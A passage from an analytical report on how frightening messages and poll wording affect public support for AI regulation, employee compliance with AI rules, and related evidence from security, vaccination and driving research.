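The survey's design probably explains part of the gap. The polling company did not allow a link beside the question about signing, so people reached the link only on the last screen, after answering more questions. Signing was also public, whereas the survey answers were anonymous.

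Battiston and colleagues could not match the signatures to the speeches, so nobody knows whether the pessimistic speech produced more of them. The last column below shows how many signatures to expect per 1,000 people if the same share of willing people, about 6.5%, signed after every speech:

| Speech | Want politicians to intervene | Say they would sign | Expected signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
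| None | 640 | 450 | 29 |
| Pessimistic | 707 | 458 | 30 |
| Balanced | 680 | 415 | 27 |
| Optimistic | 614 | 420 | 27 |

On these figures, the pessimistic speech convinces 67 more people that politicians should intervene but adds less than one signature. The signature estimate depends heavily on the assumption in the last column that 6.5% of willing people sign. If 10% signed after the pessimistic speech, there would be about 46 signatures instead of 30. A message's effect on whether people follow through could therefore matter much more than its effect on what they say they will do, but this experiment couldn't measure the effect on follow-through.

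### How long the effect lasts

The speeches had no detectable effect on policy preferences about two months later. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again in December 2024 and January 2025, and found no differences between the groups on whether politicians should intervene or on any specific policy. If all four groups shrank by the same proportion, the comparison between the pessimistic speech and no speech had a margin of error of about 5 points. The follow-up would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect if it had lasted in full, but could easily have missed an effect half that size. In the meantime, Trump had won the US election and the German government had fallen, which may have mattered more to people than a speech they read in October.

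Half of the people in the follow-up said they had become politically active on AI or automation, or would in the future, mostly by talking about it with family, friends and colleagues.

Some persuasive messages have effects that last for weeks. In a side experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), people discussed social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Their attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 (60%) remained three weeks later. If the effect of the pessimistic speech had faded at the same rate, about a fifth of the original 6.7 points would have remained after nine weeks, or about 1.4 points. The follow-up could not have detected an effect that small, so the two results are compatible.

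The main experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that surveys overstate how much messages change attitudes in ordinary life. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For some participants, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation during a survey moved attitudes by 0.36. One reason for the difference is that 40% of the people assigned to this chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income.

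Experiments with frightening articles have the same weakness. If an article raises support for a testing rule by 6 points among its readers, but only one adult in ten reads it, national support rises by 0.6 points. A real campaign can repeat its message for years, which may partly make up for its limited reach.

### Changing minds and prompting action

A message can also get people to act while barely changing their opinions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in Britain. Some participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI model that tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group talked with a model about a neutral topic. To sign, people had to go to a separate website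 and enter their name and email address.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petitions by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, where support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models and their methods of persuasion. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that led to the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight in the other. With so few versions, these correlations are very imprecise, and the true value of the second could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

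The results for factual arguments are clearer. In the first experiment, models told to rely on information about the issue raised support for the petitions by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for models given other instructions, but both groups got about the same number of signatures. In the second, information was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the techniques.

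One likely explanation is that different people were responding. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who already had. When AI rules are already popular, a frightening article has few opponents to persuade but many inactive supporters it could move to act. An experiment that measured only support would miss any increase in action among those supporters.

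The petitions were not about AI, and the experiments did not compare frightening messages with calm ones. All the strategies increased signing, including one that appealed to emotion and one that helped people plan how they would act. Signing a petition takes only a minute or two, so these results are weaker evidence about whether people would do something that takes longer, such as attending a protest.

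People in the British conversations were asked to sign, whereas the politician asked for nothing in the speeches and promised that someone else would act. A campaigner who wants readers to contact their representative should therefore probably ask them to, and not assume that a frightening description of AI will be enough.

### Supporting a rule and obeying one

Voters who want AI companies to test their models don't have to do the testing, but employees who support a rule on chatbots may have to follow it every day.

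Suppose an accounting firm bans staff from putting client files into public chatbots. An accountant who thinks the ban is sensible and would vote to make it law may still paste in a spreadsheet, because it saves her an hour and her file is unlikely to be the one that leaks. A more frightening warning might strengthen her support for the ban without making her more likely to follow it.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. In the same survey, 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI.

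No one seems to have published an experiment that frightened employees about AI and then recorded whether they followed an AI rule. Studies of unauthorised AI use at work have mostly looked at other emotions. In *Corporate AI Inadequacy and Employee Shadow Generative AI Usage*, Liu, Shan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 340 employees and linked unauthorised use to frustration with the company's own AI tools and to fear of missing out. *Effects of Task Type and Organization Identification on Shadow AI Usage* (Huang, 2026) describes a planned experiment on how employees justify breaking the rules and whether they feel proud and guilty afterwards.

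The closest evidence on worry about AI itself comes from *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of how people use ChatGPT at work. People with stronger privacy concerns used ChatGPT less often and for fewer purposes when their employer had no policy on it, but their concerns made no detectable difference when there was a policy. Worried employees may set their own limits when their employer hasn't. If so, a warning would do the most good at companies without rules. An IBM study cited by *Detecting Shadow AI* found that only 37% of organisations had policies to manage AI or detect unauthorised use. But people who use ChatGPT less are not necessarily following a rule, and this comparison can't show that worry caused the lower use.

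Fear of punishment may matter more for compliance than fear of AI. *Exploring the Drivers of Content Entrepreneurs' Compliance with Generative AI Policies* (2025) surveyed people in China who earn money by making online content. Those who expected misuse of generative AI to bring certain, severe and swift penalties said they were more willing to comply, as did those who saw compliance as the social norm. Earlier research on workplace security rules gives mixed results. In one study the paper reviews, employees who thought they would be caught were more willing to comply, but those who expected harsh penalties were less willing.

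This distinction matters most for AI companies. A developer can believe that its new model is safe and still test it because the law requires it to and the regulator is likely to check. Public fear could help pass that law, but the company's compliance would depend mainly on enforcement. None of these studies measured how companies respond.

Warnings could also lead employees to hide rule-breaking. After an alarming memo, fewer people might admit to using a banned chatbot even if just as many still used it, and a survey would wrongly show better compliance. To avoid this error, researchers would need to record what employees do on their computers. If a frightening memo reduced the share of employees who break a rule from 44% to 40%, an experiment would need about 2,400 employees in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

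### Warnings about computer security

Computer security researchers have recorded how people behave after a frightening message. In *When information security depends on font size*, Ebert, Ackermann and Bearth (2022) asked 1,486 people in Britain to try out two websites, supposedly to compare how easy they were to use. One was a fake shop selling sex toys. Visitors saw a banner with options to accept or decline cookies, which websites use to track people. Some also saw a red warning to press "Decline".

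Without a warning, 22% of visitors declined. With a severe warning in large print, which said that the site recorded their activity and shared it with other companies, 61% declined. The same warning in small print led 40% to decline, and a large-print warning about something harmless led 42% to decline. A harmless warning in small print made no significant difference. Print size therefore mattered about as much as the severity of the warning, which suggests that alarming messages may work partly by getting people's attention.

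This is good evidence that a frightening message can change behaviour immediately. It is weaker evidence about workplace AI rules, because visitors could decline with one click and lost almost nothing by doing so, while an employee who obeys a chatbot ban gives up useful help. The warning also appeared just as visitors were deciding. An employer could copy that by showing a notice whenever someone tries to upload a file, which would probably achieve more than a yearly training video.

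*You've been Phished!*, a field experiment by Shuraida with 286 employees of a Canadian university, measured a response that took slightly more effort. A director emailed all of them about the dangers of phishing, in which attackers use fake messages to steal passwords. The director explained that people who learn to recognise such messages rarely fall for them, and invited staff to take two training modules lasting less than five minutes in total. One group's email began by saying that they had already been victims of a simulated attack.

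In that group, 32.6% completed the training, compared with 22% of the others. The gap of nearly 11 points barely exceeds its margin of error of about 10. Seven weeks after the emails, the university sent another fake phishing message. Among trained employees, those who had received the more personal warning were less likely to fall for it. That comparison is weaker evidence because employees chose whether to take the training.

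Both groups received a frightening email, so the experiment shows the effect of making a threat personal, not the effect of fear itself. An employer could make an AI warning more personal in the same way, for example by telling a department that its own client files had turned up in a public chatbot. But nearly three-quarters of the employees did not complete the training, even with a warning from a director and an explanation of why the training works.

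How employees react to fear may also depend on their managers. Temple University's *How fear shapes cybersecurity in the age of AI* (2026) describes a study in which fear of security threats eased when employees believed their organisation's leaders valued security. A warning about AI might be less credible from a manager who ignores the company's AI rules.

### Vaccination and driving

In vaccination research, fear appeals look less effective when the outcome measured is closer to behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* found significant effects on attitudes to vaccination in 9 of the 13 studies that measured them. For intentions to get vaccinated, 18 of 38 studies found a significant positive effect. The only study that recorded actual vaccinations, which was on tetanus, found no difference.

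Counting significant results is a crude method, and one study of behaviour is not conclusive, but the pattern is consistent with other research. Meta-analyses cited in the review found that people's intentions account for only 28% of the variation in their behaviour. A long queue, a cancelled trip or a clinic that has run out of vaccine can stop someone who meant to get vaccinated.

Getting vaccinated is a single act that takes some effort, which makes it more like attending a protest than like obeying a workplace rule every day. Vaccination studies may overstate how well fear appeals would prompt action on AI, because a vaccine directly protects the person who gets it. Nationality may also matter, since fear appeals significantly raised vaccination intentions in only a third of the American studies, compared with 87.5% of the Chinese ones.

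Research on driving is closer to the problem of workplace compliance. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) combined 13 experiments with 3,044 participants, who saw either threatening road safety messages or none. The messages made people much more afraid (*r* = 0.64, or *d* of about 1.7) but had no significant effect on their driving (*r* = 0.03, or *d* of about 0.06). The margin of error rules out an effect on driving larger than about *d* = 0.14.

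Only four of the 13 experiments measured fear, so the results for fear and for driving come largely from different people. Most of the driving results are stated intentions, and the rest come from simulators and video tests of how fast people choose to drive. When Carey and colleagues looked at intentions separately, the effect was still close to zero. In this case, people were frightened but still did not plan to drive differently, so the problem began before the step from intention to behaviour.

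In five of the experiments, people whose self-esteem depended on their driving reported riskier intentions after a reminder of death. Employees who pride themselves on how quickly they work with AI might resist a frightening memo in a similar way. Speeding and unauthorised chatbot use also both save time, usually do no visible harm and often go unnoticed, so people's repeated experience makes the warning seem exaggerated.

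## How the wording of a restriction changes support for it

Campaigners choose which rule to ask for as well as how frightening to make their message, and the choice of rule can greatly affect poll results. People usually compare a restriction with the other options the pollster offers, so the same ban can look popular or unpopular depending on what those options are.

### One ban, two results

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between approaches to regulating advanced AI, two at a time. The institute calls its research independent but also campaigns on AI policy, so the exact questions, published in its *AI Toplines* (2026), are worth reading.

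"No regulation" would leave users solely responsible for illegal activity and place no extra rules on the companies that make the models. Mandatory standards, labeled "regulatory guardrails" in the survey, would require companies to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models. The ban would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe.

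| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

In polling by the AI Policy Institute (2026), 63% of voters chose a ban over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over standards. A campaigner for a ban could truthfully cite the first figure, and an opponent the second. The institute says it tested some wordings on separate random groups, but its crosstabs show about 1,007 answers to each of the three questions, so the same people evidently answered all of them. At least 42% of voters therefore chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards.

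The ban might have done better against standards if the two descriptions had been more alike. The description of standards included measures to stop people from making bioweapons with AI and to stop AI from evading human control, which amounts to a small fear appeal with a promise that the response will work. The description of the ban mentioned no specific danger. Voters may have preferred standards partly because they could see what standards would prevent.

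The institute also says it presented regulation alongside the counterargument. Many questions in the survey do include one, but these three don't mention slower innovation, cost or competition with China. If voters saw the questions in the published order, they had already read about cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control several times, which may have raised support for both kinds of restriction.

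Support for something close to a ban was much higher on an earlier question in the same survey, where 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. But that statement didn't say that building it would be illegal, and it offered no alternative. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when they have nothing to weigh them against.

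### The data centre example

The institute ran a similar comparison on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Voters first chose between allowing data centres in their community with no AI-specific rules and banning new ones, and they favoured the ban by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was to allow data centres with safeguards on their AI systems, support for the identically worded ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose to allow the data centres.

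The fall was almost the same in every political group, at 19 points among Democrats, 20 among Republicans and 18 among independents. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) describes the result as "majority support" for a data centre with safeguards, but the 47% who supported one were a plurality.

Nobody had to change their mind to produce this fall. Suppose each voter has a fixed ranking of the three possibilities:

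| Ranking, best to worst | Choice when the alternative has no rules | Choice when the alternative has safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| No data centre, safeguards, no rules | Ban | Ban |
| Safeguards, no data centre, no rules | Ban | Allow |
| Safeguards, no rules, no data centre | Allow | Allow |

The voters in the middle row account for the change. They rank a regulated data centre first, a ban second and an unregulated data centre last. A poll that offered only a ban or an unregulated data centre would count them as supporters of a ban, and a politician who then proposed one could be surprised when they switched to a compromise. Conversely, an industry that defeats every proposed safeguard may push these voters towards a ban.

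The finding that 57% support a ban is incomplete without the alternative, which was to allow data centres with no AI-specific rules. The same is true of support for a pause or a ban on releasing AI models. Fixed rankings of the options are only one explanation for the fall in support. Some voters may have had no settled view and picked the option that sounded more responsible.

The safeguards in this question covered AI safety, security, transparency and help for displaced workers, but not electricity bills or noise. A poll whose conditions addressed electricity costs found less support for a ban. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports a July survey of 2,202 registered voters by Morning Consult. Fifty-seven percent preferred clear rules, including protection against higher bills, and 23% preferred a moratorium on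 all new data centres. A second question described a proposed data centre that would have to disclose its electricity use, pay for the electrical infrastructure it needed and go through a public review. On those terms, 58% would let it go ahead and 24% would stop it.

Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, got a similar result with a different condition. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a memo on the poll, calls opinion "deeply fluid" and says voters are receptive to data centres that run on wind and solar power. Each of these three groups found that voters would accept data centres on the terms it favoured. Perhaps all three sets of terms address real worries, or perhaps almost any sensible condition reassures people. To find out, a pollster would have to test the conditions against one another and against one that does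 nothing useful.

### Eight questions about federal oversight

Support for federal oversight of AI was more stable than support for a ban. The AI Policy Institute asked about it in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%:

| Option | Compared with | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | No regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% |
| A law requiring safety tests before release | Opposing it | 71% | 72% | 72% |
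| A focus on safety review | A focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 74% | 62% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs | Light-touch oversight | 68% | 76% | 64% |
| Required review | Voluntary review | 65% | 70% | 62% |
| Formal safety review | Opposing it | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 67% | 61% |
| Government testing for national security risks | Opposing it | 59% | 56% | 65% |

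The questions described different policies, so the 19-point range is not purely an effect of wording. Two of the questions are fairly comparable. Both were about testing before release, and both gave an argument on each side, including that testing would slow AI development. The stricter proposal, a law requiring companies to run the tests, had 71% support, while 59% supported an existing arrangement in which government experts run them. Voters may prefer a law to a cooperative arrangement, or dislike giving government experts the job. The question about the law also appeared 20 questions later in the published list, after many more mentions of danger.

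Republicans and Democrats differed little on most of these questions, but Republicans were 9 points more supportive of national security testing. Elsewhere in the survey, they were also more supportive of cybersecurity requirements for AI developers (71% to 65%) and export controls on AI (72% to 61%). These policies fit Republican concerns about foreign threats, and Republicans often prefer specific measures to "more regulation". The testing question also described something Trump's government was already doing, which could have attracted Republicans and put off Democrats.

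With about 340 Republicans and 360 Democrats in the sample, a gap of less than roughly 10 points could be due to chance. Most of these gaps are smaller than that, so the survey can't show which party favors a particular kind of oversight more.

The institute calls the 11-point difference on export controls the widest partisan gap in its study, but its own topline results show wider ones. When the choice was between a temporary ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban, a gap of 17 points. The gap was only 5 points when the choice was between mandatory standards and no regulation. The parties therefore agreed less on the strictest rule than on moderate ones.

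Democrats and Republicans can also disagree more about how dangerous AI is than about what to do about it. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. However, that September poll came days after Trump's "hoax" remark and three months after the institute's survey.

### Polls on pauses and superintelligence

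The first polls about a pause also got different results with different wording. In spring 2023, after technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause, YouGov worded the question three ways and found 58% to 61% support. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, then polled 2,444 American adults with a more neutral wording and estimated that 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it.

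In one version of its question, YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities told respondents only that "some" had, and added that others disagreed. Hearing the opposing view can't easily explain the whole difference in support, because YouGov still found 60% support in a version that included a statement of opposition. The two pollsters also recruited different people.

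Two polls can differ widely even when their wording is similar. On another question in the same survey, Rethink Priorities estimated that 70% of Americans wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the FDA regulates medicines. Monmouth University had found 55% three months earlier with a very similar question. The gap of 7 to 10 points on the pause is therefore weak evidence that neutral wording lowered support.

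Recent polls disagree far more about stopping AI development:

| Poll (2026) | Answer | Share giving it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can demonstrate control | 82% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | A temporary ban is better than no regulation | 63% |
| Bryson Gillette, September | Oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% |
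| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | A temporary ban is better than mandatory standards | 21% |

The figure of 58% comes from a survey of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). The firm defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. In the same survey, 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. People can oppose what companies do without supporting a law against it.

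Quinnipiac's figure is low partly because respondents could choose slower development instead. Without that option, some of those who picked it would presumably have chosen to stop development and others to continue it. Questions about pace, such as the AP-NORC one reported by Ortutay and Sanders, don't specify a policy, so someone who thinks AI is developing too fast could favour any of the rules in the table or none of them.

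### Why wording and fear are hard to compare

In the two larger experiments, reading about AI's harms raised support for regulation by the equivalent of about 4 points. Support for a ban fell by 42 points when the alternative was "mandatory standards" instead of "no regulation". These results measure support for different things, regulation in one case and a ban in the other, so they don't show that wording matters ten times as much as fear.

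But an article's effect is a change in how people answer one question, which requires some of them to form a new opinion. The 42-point difference is between two questions and doesn't require that. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that opposition to a local data centre rose by 12 points to 61% between spring and summer, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was unchanged. Some people had changed their opinion of data centres, for whatever reason, whereas the 19-point fall in the AI Policy Institute's survey occurred within a single questionnaire.

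A pollster can also make the gap almost as large as they like by choosing which alternatives to offer, since nearly any ban will beat an option that everyone hates. Voters who switch from a ban to mandatory standards still want a restriction, so campaigners who would be content with standards keep their support.

The wording also affects how much a frightening article can raise support. Because of the ceiling problem, an article has much less room to raise support from 82% than from 21%. Roniger's fear article did relatively well at raising support for a pause, possibly in part because of the question she asked about it.

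### An experiment that varies both

To compare the two influences fairly, researchers would have to vary both in the same experiment. They could randomly assign people to read either a frightening article about AI or a calm one with the same facts, and then randomly offer them a temporary ban against either no regulation or mandatory standards. The description of the ban would be identical throughout, and every option would be about the same length and name the same dangers. These invented results show the share choosing the ban:

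| | Ban or no regulation | Ban or mandatory standards |
|---|---|---|
| Calm article | 60% | 22% |
| Frightening article | 64% | 30% |
| Effect of fear | +4 points | +8 points |

Here fear raises support for the ban more when the alternative is mandatory standards than when it is no regulation. That could happen if frightening articles make standards look inadequate by weakening people's faith in safety testing, as Hou and colleagues' "Doomsday" packet seemed to do. If fear only makes people want some kind of rule, it should raise support for the ban more when the alternative is no regulation. The article would persuade people who had preferred no regulation, but give them no reason to choose a ban over standards. Asking people how afraid they felt and how well they thought each policy would work would help explain either pattern.

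The experiment would need nearly 17,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point difference between the two effects of fear. Asking everyone to rank all three options after reading would cost less, because each person would provide both comparisons. But researchers could no longer tell whether seeing only two options changes what people prefer.
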